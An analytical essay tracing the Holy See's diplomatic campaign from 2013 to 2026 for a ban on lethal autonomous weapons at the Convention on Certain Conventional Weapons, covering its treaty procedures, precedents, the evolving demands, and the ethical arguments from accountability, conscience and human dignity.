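# The Holy See's diplomatic campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

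## The convention, the weapons and the Holy See's seat in Geneva

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has argued since November 2013 that no machine should decide to kill a person, and it has asked other states to ban such weapons. It has done so mainly in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons. The parties held their first expert meeting on LAWS in May 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016 to continue the work. They have not agreed on a ban or on a definition of LAWS.

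### How the convention works

Governments adopted the CCW in Geneva on 10 October 1980. It opened for signature in April 1981 and came into force in December 1983, and the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists 128 parties. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the convention as a framework that deals with technical matters such as scope, entry into force and amendment, with the substantive rules in annexed protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. The negotiators adopted three protocols in 1980, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby-traps, and on incendiary weapons. This structure let later conferences add Protocol IV on blinding lasers in 1995 and Protocol V on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

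A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 of the 128 parties as having accepted Protocol IV by March 2025. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that accepted it.

Getting such a protocol adopted is the harder part, because CCW parties decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, which is less than unanimity. A government can put its reservations on record, let the text through and then decline to join the treaty. But a single government can block a text by objecting, and Ebo and Prizeman, both officials in the UN disarmament office, report growing complaints that the rule works as a de facto veto. They add that in the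 Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, a lone objector allows governments that share its view to keep quiet.

The CCW's Review Conference of December 2021 is a good example. Parties hold these conferences about every five years to set the convention's future work. Twenty countries wanted to discuss whether the incendiary weapons protocol was still adequate, and Ireland proposed informal consultations. Russia and Cuba blocked the proposal, as Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) recounts. At the same conference, most states wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (a treaty or protocol that obliges those who join it). A few military powers objected, so the others had to settle for a mandate to consider proposals. The GGE has had to work by consensus since then too. According to the agenda that the United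 Nations (2026) published for the group's sessions of March and September 2026, its task was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature".

### The ban on blinding lasers

The Holy See's favoured precedent is Protocol IV. On 13 May 2014 its envoy, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, told the first expert meeting on LAWS that states had to act before the technology spread, as they had with blinding lasers. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint his statement and the Holy See's other main texts up to 2016 in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*.

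The laser campaign began badly in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states opposed the request, and according to Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At one, experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

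By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken for a protocol in the preparatory talks, and only the United States opposed any protocol. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, and an American manufacturer was about to produce a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thought these developments helped because ministries could no longer treat the problem as remote. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. On 1 September, three weeks before the Review Conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it supported a ban on lasers designed to blind permanently. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

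The Holy See was one of the first 20 states to consent to the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which needed 20 to enter into force. In a press release reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy as *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998), the ICRC called it only the second ban in history on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. The first was the 1868 ban on exploding bullets.

So the convention can produce a preventive ban, even after early indifference. I would not draw much more from the parallel, if only because the 1995 text is so narrow.

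The ICRC had proposed to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, and several governments refused. The ban adopted in 1995 covers the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not their production, which the ICRC was still asking governments to stop through national measures in 1998. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, even though these can blind by accident. A similar ban on autonomy is harder to define, because autonomy is a way of operating many different weapons and not a device with one purpose. The 1995 consensus also depended on the one declared opponent changing its position beforehand.

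### A full party without an army

The Holy See is an observer at the United Nations, not a member, so its ambassador in Geneva has the title of Permanent Observer. At CCW meetings, however, the Holy See sits as a full party. It joins treaties in its own name, and Vatican City State's *Accession to international conventions* lists the Geneva Conventions and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

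The UN Treaty Collection dates the Holy See's accession to the CCW to 22 July 1997. The convention took effect for it on 22 January 1998, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons*. It accepted the three original protocols on joining, and the Dutch database gives the same July date for Protocol IV. A later declaration by the Holy See (2005) dates the accession to 16 June 1997. The July date counts in law because it is the depositary's, but the Holy See may have signed the document on the June date and deposited it with the UN the following month.

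In the declaration attached to its accession to the CCW, the Holy See called the recent changes to the mines protocol "insufficient and inadequate" and asked for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. That December it signed the separate treaty that bans them, which states had negotiated outside the CCW. It reported that it had no stockpile to destroy, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Holy See*. In November 2005 Tomasi asked CCW parties for a moratorium on sub-munitions, the small bombs that cluster weapons scatter, and for a mandate to study them. The Holy See later asked for a moratorium and a mandate on autonomous weapons as well.

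As a party to the convention, the Holy See has the same procedural rights as Russia or the United States. Its diplomats speak alongside those of other states, submit working papers and propose mandates, and they could in principle block a consensus. Observers such as campaign groups have a much weaker position, and disputes over their rights do not affect the Holy See's seat. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with limits on observers, and the annual meeting went ahead informally. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that another dispute over observer rights disrupted the opening of the Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026.

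The Holy See cannot offer to give up a weapon in exchange for concessions from other states, and its signature on a ban would change no army's conduct. A ban would also put it at no military disadvantage, and a defence ministry may well give its advice less weight for that reason. It therefore has to rely on argument and alliances. Alice de La Rochefoucauld directs the Catholic foundation that published the 2017 collection of texts. She wrote there that the mission was working towards a mandate to negotiate a ban, together with partner states, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

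Four archbishops have led the mission during the campaign: Silvano Tomasi (2003–2016), Ivan Jurkovič (2016–2021), Fortunatus Nwachukwu (2021–2023) and Ettore Balestrero, who took up the post in 2023 and still held it in 2025 (Independent Catholic News, 2025).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that performs the "critical functions" of selecting a target and engaging it by itself. A machine that only flies, navigates and collects data by itself does not qualify. The US Department of Defense uses much the same criterion. The Holy See's working paper of 7 April 2016 similarly describes a weapon that can identify, select and trigger action on a target without human supervision.

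The last human decision comes earlier with an autonomous weapon than with a remotely piloted drone. A drone's operator watches the video at a control station, picks the target and fires. For an autonomous weapon, someone sets an area and a description of the target and launches the weapon, and then sensors and software determine who or what it hits, and when. The same aircraft could work either way. The Holy See has objected to both kinds, and Tomasi said in 2014 that autonomous weapons, like drones, had a deficit that compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, could not fix by itself.

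A ban applies only to the weapons its definition covers. Dominique Lambert, the University of Namur professor who wrote the main study in the 2017 collection, assumes that a physical robot can be recovered after use, and so excludes cruise missiles. Read strictly, this assumption would also exclude a munition that hunts for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The 2016 working paper does not include this condition. In its paper of 16 April 2015, the mission had wanted the ban to cover any lethal system that might escape effective human control, whether or not it was fully autonomous.

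### The 2016 test of control

The working paper of April 2016 breaks "control" into three things that can be checked: the amount and duration of supervision, the predictability of the machine, and its surroundings, which the mission divided into geographical boundaries, contents (people and goods) and likely events. The paper defines human control as "significant" only if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, all the machine's behaviours are well known, and the environment is "perfectly circumscribed and known". Mauri treats this as the Holy See's version of meaningful human control, the phrase most diplomats use for enough supervision and understanding for a person to decide on the use of force and answer for it.

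In discussing the predictability of unarmed robots, the mission distinguished between knowing everything a machine might do and knowing what it will do at a given moment, and asked only for the former. A machine that can reprogram itself does not meet even that standard. The paper's example is a repair robot inside a nuclear power plant, which carries no weapon and works within a well-marked perimeter but is dangerous if it can rewrite its own behaviour.

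In a warship's defence against incoming missiles, radar detects a fast object, a computer classifies it as a threat or not from its track, and a gun fires without an order. If the system runs on fixed rules and does not learn, the crew can know its whole range of behaviour. Supervision is more doubtful, because an officer can switch the system off but may have only seconds to do so. Mauri counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if its speed makes any human reaction ineffective. The open sea is also never "perfectly" known, because a friendly helicopter or an airliner may enter the zone. The ship's gun therefore probably fails on a literal reading, but it passes on a more practical one if the crew has a clear sector, turns the system on only under threat and can stop it before it fires on the wrong object.

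A ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself would take this defence away from navies, and any one of their governments could block it under the consensus rule. The control test supports regulation instead, with limits on sector and duration and a working off switch. The Holy See's paper of November 2026 would allow this. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) summarises the proposal as a treaty that would prohibit systems that target people or may kill by accident, and regulate the rest. The same gun could be prohibited if it were left on automatic beside a busy air route.

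The second case is a munition that circles over a town looking for people who match a description, such as men carrying rifles, and dives on the first one it finds. Even if its makers added a radio link so that an operator could call it off, and froze its software so that it no longer learned, its surroundings would still be too unpredictable for it. One can draw a line around a town, but nobody can list who is inside or what will happen there in the next hour. A policeman might cross the street with a rifle, a fighter might throw his down to surrender, or a family might come out of a cellar. The mission had warned in 2015 that future wars would take place mainly in cities, so this case is an important one.

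Restrictions on design cannot fix that failure. Requiring a person to examine and approve each attack may make the munition acceptable, but it would then work like a piloted drone and no longer be autonomous. Under the test, a munition that chooses its targets by itself should be prohibited.

None of the three conditions depends on what the target is. An automatic gun covering a sealed, empty strip of border, with fixed rules and a guard at the switch, might arguably meet all three and still select a person to shoot. A treaty based on the control test alone could therefore permit such a gun. The mission's 2016 paper treats handing a life-or-death decision to a machine as a separate objection. By November 2026 the Holy See had written human targets into the prohibition itself, and Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the wording.

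## What the Holy See asked for, 2013 to 2026

The Holy See began by asking states to discuss the ethics of new weapons. In 2015 it called for a ban. By December 2021 it wanted a binding treaty and, until states agreed on one, a moratorium (a temporary halt to developing and using the weapons). The intended scope of the ban is harder to follow because the envoys did not always describe the weapons in the same way.

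### From armed drones to a ban

Tomasi's speech to the annual meeting of CCW parties on 14 November 2013 was mostly about armed drones. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, quotes his main request, that states weigh the humanitarian and ethical implications of drones as well as the law. He also doubted that "pre-programmed, automated technical systems" could make moral judgments over life and death, and he expected such questions to become more urgent as robotics advanced. The campaign against autonomous weapons began with that passage, which was a side point at the time. In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, Tomasi (2014) described the 2013 speech as exclusively about armed drones.

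CCW parties adopted their first mandate to discuss LAWS in 2013, and Tomasi addressed the resulting expert meeting on 13 May 2014. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives the full text. He said that humans must stay "in the loop" when deciding whether other humans live or die, and he wanted a "multilateral approach to questioning" the development of these weapons. He ended by asking states to recognise that human involvement is essential, that machines cannot replace moral reasoning, that the weapons will spread, and that removing humans from lethal decisions is short-sighted. He did not ask for a treaty or a prohibition.

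Tomasi came closest to asking for a ban when he compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers. The protocol on blinding lasers is a ban, so a listener could reasonably infer that he wanted another one. Dating the Holy See's support for a ban to May 2014 relies on this inference, because he did not explicitly ask for one in the speech. De La Rochefoucauld gives the inference some support in the collection she edited with Saldi, writing that the mission had worked "from the beginning" for a mandate to negotiate a ban. If she is right, the diplomats were seeking more in private than Tomasi asked for in public. However, she was writing three years later, for a foundation allied with the mission.

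Tomasi's public request was still modest that November. He asked the parties to renew the mandate on LAWS and to keep an official record of the statements and debates. He hoped they would eventually decide on "indispensable measures", which he did not name. He also warned that the CCW should still discuss armed drones despite the new mandate, and suggested that it also discuss explosive weapons in populated areas.

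Tomasi asked for a ban in April 2015. In the speech that Vatican Radio published, he called it "wise to prohibit" systems that have lethal capacity and escape effective human control. In its longer paper of 16 April, the mission was firmer in places. It called for a definitive prohibition of completely autonomous robots and, in the last sentence, raised the possibility of also banning the research behind uncontrollable weapons. Tomasi did not specify what kind of agreement should contain the ban.

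His successor, Jurkovič, presented the mission's working paper on 11 April 2016, after the chairman of that year's expert meeting had asked delegations for their positions ahead of the Review Conference in December. According to the text in Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer*, Jurkovič made a case for "collective action" to prohibit the development and use of LAWS. He wanted the CCW itself to make a "courageous decision", as it had on other weapons. On research he urged only caution, a more careful position than the 2015 paper's.

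Jurkovič repeated much of this almost word for word on 22 November 2018. Catholic Online's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes him asking for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit LAWS, and calling prompt action "an imperative duty". By then other delegations had proposed several possible outcomes. The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* quotes him stressing that these proposals all took a multilateral approach and kept a human being at the centre of decisions to use force.

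### A treaty, a moratorium and a deadline

Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, told the Sixth Review Conference on 15 December 2021 that he was disappointed at how little the GGE had achieved, as Zengarini reports in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. He asked for negotiations on a legally binding instrument and for a moratorium in the meantime. Zengarini describes both as repeated requests, so the Holy See had probably asked for a moratorium before 2021.

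The Holy See also submitted a working paper to that conference on how to turn ethical concerns about LAWS into rules (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3). The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales dates the paper to 20 December 2021, three days after the conference closed. This may be the publication date, since the mission later cited the paper as a conference document.

In 2021 the Holy See demanded "adequate, meaningful and consistent" human supervision, and Putzer explained each adjective. Supervision is adequate if it preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with IHL. It is meaningful if concern for the human person guides the research, development and use of a weapon even where no specific rule exists. He based this on the Martens Clause, under which the laws of humanity and the public conscience protect people in war even where no treaty applies. Supervision is consistent if a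 weapon can never act against the purpose or result that the human authority has prescribed for its use. Only the consistency requirement is close to the 2015 criterion, under which no lethal system should be able to exceed the limits its commander had set.

This demand was in one respect softer than those of 2016 and 2018. Jurkovič had asked states to prohibit a type of weapon, while Putzer, in Zengarini's account, asked for a binding framework with a standard of supervision. The practical effect might be much the same, since a weapon that nobody can supervise would fail the standard. But a government can accept the standard and then claim that its own weapons already meet it, which is harder to do with a ban on a listed type.

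Putzer also proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence to promote "the fullest possible exchange" of science and technology for peaceful purposes, with every state entitled to take part. The phrase closely follows Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which provides for the same kind of exchange in nuclear energy among its parties. On this wording, the organisation would have shared civilian technology, and Putzer did not describe it as a weapons inspectorate.

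Meanwhile, the envoys had begun to talk about the weapons as a present problem. In a statement of 3 August 2021, the mission had warned of the potential of "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini drones" and of the mistakes they could make in cities without direct human supervision (quoted in Catholic Review 2021). On 6 March 2023, Nwachukwu told the GGE that such technologies, including kamikaze and swarm drones, were already spreading and that conflicts had become "playgrounds" for testing them. This weakened the parallel with the preventive ban on blinding lasers, because a moratorium in 2023 would have had to stop something that was already under way.

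In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended a binding instrument to prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Holy See's language in Geneva moved towards this scheme. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that in March 2024 Balestrero urged the GGE to prioritise both "prohibition and regulation".

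Pope Francis raised the subject with G7 leaders at Borgo Egnazia, Italy, on 14 June 2024. He asked them to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with a commitment to greater human control. He said a machine should never "choose to take the life of a human being". His request was less absolute than that principle, because "ultimately" left the timing open and the ban covered only use, whereas Jurkovič had wanted to prohibit development too.

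On 26 August, Balestrero quoted the speech to the GGE and made a more definite demand. In Balestrero (2024), *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero, Permanent Observer to the United Nations*, he called it a matter of "utmost urgency" to agree on a solid legally binding instrument, and asked for an immediate moratorium on development and use until one was agreed. He added the word "immediate" to a call for a moratorium that was at least three years old, as the headline of Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) suggests.

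In the same speech, Balestrero also supported the chair's plan to identify systems "wholly or partially incompatible" with IHL and to set prohibitions and restrictions accordingly. He welcomed the phrases "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the draft text, but wanted states to agree on what they meant.

The 2026 deadline for concluding the instrument came from Guterres. In a statement to the UN disarmament committee, evidently from autumn 2024, the Holy See strongly welcomed his recommendation for a treaty by 2026 against LAWS "that operate without human control or supervision". The Holy See (2025) repeated its support in New York on 22 May 2025, but described the instrument as "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 2026", without the qualification about human control. The omission was probably shorthand and not a wider demand, since the statement endorsed an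 existing proposal and went on to ask for meaningful human control over life and death.

In February 2026 the Holy See, represented by Monsignor Daniel Pacho, renewed its call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). A month earlier, defence secretary Pete Hegseth had told the US armed forces to incorporate AI and autonomy more fully into their planning.

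### *Magnifica humanitas* and the paper of November 2026

De La Rochefoucauld had acknowledged in 2017 that Catholic social teaching did not yet deal specifically with autonomous weapons, so the envoys had to argue from its general principles. Leo XIV changed this on 25 May 2026 with the release of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, a papal letter setting out teaching for the whole Church. In its central sentence on weapons, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Leo ruled out leaving lethal force to "opaque or automated processes" and required "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over the decision to use it.

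The US bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* lists three limits from paragraph 200 of the encyclical. A human being must always be accountable, through a clear chain of responsibility. Automated processes must not take over lethal force. And countries must build a shared framework that restrains the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure. A treaty could put these principles into law, but they don't specify which weapons it should prohibit and which it should permit.

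Leo was more direct about Geneva on 30 October 2026, when he spoke at a Vatican meeting on the future of AI. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he urged the states meeting in Geneva in November to move towards banning LAWS. He also said that the world already knew many of the ethical principles and now needed effective international bodies to apply them, with shared standards and independent oversight.

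The Holy See's paper for the Seventh Review Conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, followed within three weeks. Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, dates it to 19 November, the day before the conference ended. The encyclical influenced the paper's vocabulary. One of its four parts is headed "The imperative of effective and self-aware human agency", and the paper repeats the encyclical's demand for effective, conscious and responsible human control. InfoVaticana adds that the diplomats took up the encyclical's appeal to stop the technological arms race and insisted that disarming a technology did not mean opposing progress.

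They also started from the GGE's final report of 3 September and argued that it was time to turn the group's accumulated knowledge into a concrete framework. The central request, as Catholic Culture quotes it, was a moratorium on both development and use, together with a "clear and specific prohibition" on two classes of LAWS, those that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". According to InfoVaticana, the moratorium would begin at once and last while states negotiated the treaty, which would regulate all other LAWS.

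The Holy See also renewed its proposal for an AI organisation, possibly with a different role. InfoVaticana describes a body to supervise the development of these systems, which goes well beyond the exchange of peaceful technology that Putzer had proposed. The outlet may be loosely summarising an unchanged idea, but a supervisory role would fit Leo's October call for independent oversight.

### Whether the demand hardened

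| Date | Speaker or document | Legal form sought | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2013 | Tomasi | Attention to ethics as well as law | Armed drones, with a warning about automated systems |
| 13 May 2014 | Tomasi | Early multilateral action, no ban requested | Weapons that take humans out of life-and-death decisions |
| April 2015 | Tomasi; mission's paper of 16 April | Prohibition, instrument not specified | Lethal systems that can escape effective human control |
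| April 2016 | Jurkovič; working paper of 7 April | Prohibition by the CCW | Weapons that identify, select and attack without human supervision |
| 22 November 2018 | Jurkovič | Prohibition by the CCW | LAWS |
| December 2021 | Putzer; WP.3 | Binding instrument, moratorium meanwhile | Weapons lacking adequate, meaningful and consistent supervision |
| 26 August 2024 | Balestrero | Binding instrument, immediate moratorium | Some systems prohibited and others restricted |
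| 22 May 2025 | Holy See in New York | Binding prohibition by 2026 | LAWS |
| 19 November 2026 | WP.10 | Binding instrument, moratorium meanwhile | Ban on systems that target people or can be expected to kill or injure by accident; regulation of the rest |

The Holy See did ask for a stricter legal form over time, mostly between 2014 and 2021, and its appeals kept growing more urgent after that. In 2014 Tomasi predicted that autonomous weapons would alter the nature of warfare. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) reports that the Holy See wrote in its 2026 paper that AI weapons had already "profoundly altered" it. However, the 2026 deadline is almost here, and neither Payne nor InfoVaticana mentions a new one.

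The scope of the proposed ban did not become stricter in the same way. In 2016 the mission defined an autonomous weapon by the absence of human supervision, whatever the target, and asked the CCW to prohibit such weapons. In 2026 it based the permanent ban on who might be hurt. The 2016 proposal would have banned an armed system that patrols a closed stretch of sea without supervision and destroys uncrewed boats. The 2026 proposal would let states keep that system, subject to regulation, as long as nobody was likely to be in the area.

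A munition that searches a battlefield for tanks is harder to classify, because its software looks for a vehicle but there is a crew inside. One can argue that it targets human beings. On a narrow reading it does not, and the crew's deaths would not be accidental either, so it could escape both halves of the ban. Tomasi's words in 2014 plainly covered it, because a machine would be deciding whether other people lived or died. The phrases that Catholic Culture quotes do not settle whether the ban would cover it, so negotiators would have to decide.

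In other cases the 2026 wording is stricter. It would prohibit even the automatic border gun that might have passed the 2016 control test. This brought the Holy See into line with Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric, who called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in a joint statement in August 2026, quoted in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). The wording on accidental casualties is also stricter than the existing rule of proportionality, which allows expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive. Taken literally, it would rule out most autonomous attacks in a town.

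So the proposed ban became more exact, and for weapons aimed at objects it also became narrower. The change is smaller than it looks in the table, because the mission often used "LAWS" to mean fewer weapons than the term seems to cover. In their 2017 editorial, two of its staff, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, wanted to consider a ban on "innovative" robots with no human supervision over their programming, piloting or learning. They did not object to weapons that a person still supervised. The autumn 2024 statement in New York called for norms to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "are controlled solely by humans", which makes sense only if some of them remain in service. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* likewise expresses concern about LAWS that lack "appropriate human control".

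The moratorium is broader than the ban because it covers the development and use of all LAWS, including those the treaty would only regulate. A government that accepted the whole proposal of November 2026 would therefore have to stop developing and using any LAWS until the treaty was in force, when it could resume part of that work.

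## The arguments from dignity, conscience and accountability, and the replies to them

To justify a ban on weapons that target people, the Holy See has to explain why a machine may not attack people when a soldier may. Its envoys have given three main reasons: nobody can properly answer for what the machine does, the machine lacks the conscience needed to apply the law of war, and letting it kill people violates their dignity. The envoys usually present these reasons together, which makes it hard to see how much each one supports on its own.

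Mauri, a lawyer who served in the Holy See's delegation to the GGE, describes a case that helps to separate these arguments. In it, an autonomous weapon attacks a combatant and complies with every rule of IHL. Suppose an officer launches a munition over a road behind enemy lines, with instructions to attack armed soldiers. It finds a sentry outside a fuel depot. He is not wounded or surrendering, and no civilians are nearby. The munition identifies him correctly and kills him, as a sniper could lawfully have done.

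### Who answers for the attack

Tomasi told the expert meeting of May 2014 that autonomous weapons create an "accountability vacuum". In the text that Vatican Radio published, he said this made it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable for violations. The argument has two premises, that lethal force is acceptable only if someone can answer for it and that an autonomous weapon leaves nobody who properly can. The machine itself cannot be held accountable, because machines are "objects and not subjects", as Balestrero put it in March 2024 in the speech reported by Merlo. Jurkovič had warned in 2017 against giving robots an "electronic personality" in law.

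The mission made a more careful claim in its paper of April 2015, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. It accepted that final responsibility lies with the authority that puts the weapon into action, citing a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. But it worried that the authority could always deny responsibility by blaming a software bug, a design fault or scrambled communications. The mission expected this impunity to make the weapons more attractive, for instance for targeted killings.

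Governments could do a lot about that problem by making commanders legally answerable for whatever their weapons do, and by requiring each weapon to keep a record so that investigators can check a claimed malfunction. The Holy See mission's own maxim supports such a law.

The Holy See's mission argued that engineers cannot easily reproduce intention in a machine, so the principle of double effect cannot be applied when a machine selects the target. Catholic moralists use this principle to judge an act with both good and bad results. Suppose an air force bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will also kill a night watchman. The principle may permit the raid if the pilots mean only to destroy the factory and the harm is not disproportionate. It never permits the raid if they want the watchman dead to frighten his neighbours, even though the two raids might look identical from the ground.

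One could reply that the commander's intention is enough to make him responsible, as it is with an artillery shell. This works as long as the weapon does roughly what he expected. If it kills people in an attack that nobody foresaw, he did not intend those deaths, and it would be unfair to punish him as if he had. So there is an accountability gap, but only when the weapon does something unforeseen.

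In the sentry's case, the officer meant to kill enemy soldiers on that road, and the weapon killed one without malfunctioning or killing any civilians. Mauri accepts that this raises no accountability problem, at least on the face of it, but says that the Holy See would object anyway.

### Prudence and mercy

The argument from conscience begins with the rules of distinction and proportionality, under which attackers must aim only at military targets and must not cause excessive harm to civilians. In 2015 the mission argued that applying these rules takes prudence, which Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood as the virtue of applying universal knowledge to particular situations. People acquire prudence through experience, and they need it both to understand what a rule is for and to see which features of a situation matter. Sometimes they have to break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit,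 and the mission asked how anyone could program a machine to do that. For example, a soldier ordered to fire on armed men might hold his fire if he saw a boy carrying his dead father's rifle to a checkpoint to hand it in.

In 2016 the mission added that even a machine that could tell soldiers from civilians could not judge proportionality, because the concepts involved cannot be quantified. It compared this task to the work of a judge, which nobody thinks consists of applying rules mechanically.

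Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that machines may come to obey the law better than soldiers do, because soldiers panic, tire and take revenge. The mission acknowledged the point about revenge in 2015 and replied that an officer with serious training in the law and a feeling for human values can reduce the barbarity of war. That is true of good officers, but machines should be compared with the soldiers armies have. If a machine made fewer unlawful attacks than an ordinary infantry company, the mission's reply would not be enough.

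Objections to present technology also weaken as it improves. The mission's 2021 warning about drone swarms, for example, rested partly on the risk of bias learned from limited data, as Catholic Review reported. Engineers can try to fix this with more data and better tests. The claim that prudence is "not programmable" is also weaker than it was in 2016. The mission was thinking mainly of software that applies formal rules, and wrote that even a machine able to reprogram itself would still be following rules. Today's AI systems learn from huge numbers of examples and can often interpret a vague instruction in context, though this doesn't show that they can judge proportionality in a battle.

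The envoys' objections always went beyond reliability. Tomasi said in 2014 that technical compliance with the law of war, "even if possible", would not be sufficient. According to InfoVaticana, the paper of November 2026 bases distinction and proportionality on "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. On this view, a machine could reach the right answer every time and still not exercise the virtue the decision requires. Better technology would not answer that objection, but the objection is no longer about whether the machine obeys the law.

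The munition applied both rules correctly in the sentry's case, so the remaining question is about mercy rather than reliability. Tomasi argued that human beings are innately averse to killing and that this aversion sometimes leads to compassion in war. A sniper who saw the sentry sit down and unfold a letter from home might decide not to shoot, but the munition will attack as long as the sentry meets its criteria. Its designers could add an exception for men reading letters, but the munition would then be applying another criterion, not showing compassion.

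However, no law obliges a soldier to spare a legitimate target. Mauri concedes that the argument from mercy has "at best a moral relevance". The argument also depends on the chance that a human would spare the sentry, and most snipers would probably fire. Someone who wants to prohibit this attack therefore has to show that it wrongs the sentry even if a human would have killed him too.

### What dignity has to prove

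That leaves the argument from dignity to carry the ban on its own. The mission never set it out formally, but its papers and speeches between 2014 and 2017 supply the parts:

1. A decision to kill a person requires someone who can recognise that person as a fellow human being.
2. Recognising a person takes more than detecting one. It includes the capacity to be touched by another's suffering.
3. A machine only detects. In Jurkovič's words of November 2017, for a machine a human person is "only a datum".
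4. So no machine may make the decision, however accurate it is.

The second premise comes from the mission's 2015 paper, which draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. He held that meeting another person face to face awakens conscience and responsibility. The mission foresaw the objection that designers could program a robot to detect emotions and imitate empathy. It answered that empathy means sharing another's burden, not just responding to facial signs, and added in 2016 that such sharing requires a body. In *Machines must never decide over life and death*, Nass (2026) defends the ban on similar grounds, saying that a machine has neither conscience nor an understanding of human dignity.

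Levinas's image seems to count against artillery as well as autonomous weapons. A crew shelling a trench from a map reference sees no faces, yet the Holy See has not asked the CCW to ban artillery. In the 2015 paper the mission used Levinas mostly to argue that a war without human contact offers fewer openings for dialogue and peace. That argument is about consequences and does not establish that a particular victim has been wronged.

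The argument is stronger if it requires a human decision rather than an encounter with the person killed. Mauri asks for human deliberation in every use of lethal force against a person. He cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that a killing has meaning only if someone does it for a reason, and that a machine cannot understand the significance of its actions. An artillery officer who cannot see the men in a trench has still decided to kill them, at that moment, for a reason. An officer who launches an autonomous munition may have decided that any armed soldier on a certain road will die, but know nothing about the sentry it kills.

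Defenders of the weapons can reply that this difference is too small to support a ban, because both officers chose a place and a kind of target, and only the delay and the amount of detail differ. A defender of the ban can point to the anti-personnel mine, which also kills whoever sets it off without anyone deciding to kill that person. The Holy See wants to prohibit those mines completely, so its envoys' position is at least consistent. But the argument for the ban depends on a line between deciding to kill particular people and deciding to kill whoever turns up, and many real attacks fall between the two.

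Insisting on a human decision could also lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The Holy See can answer that armies could often keep the machine's accuracy and still have a person decide. This answer doesn't work where the enemy jams the radio link or an attack leaves no time for a decision, and these situations are among the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. In those cases, a supporter of the dignity argument has to accept some loss of life for the sake of the principle, and the envoys' main texts do not discuss how much.

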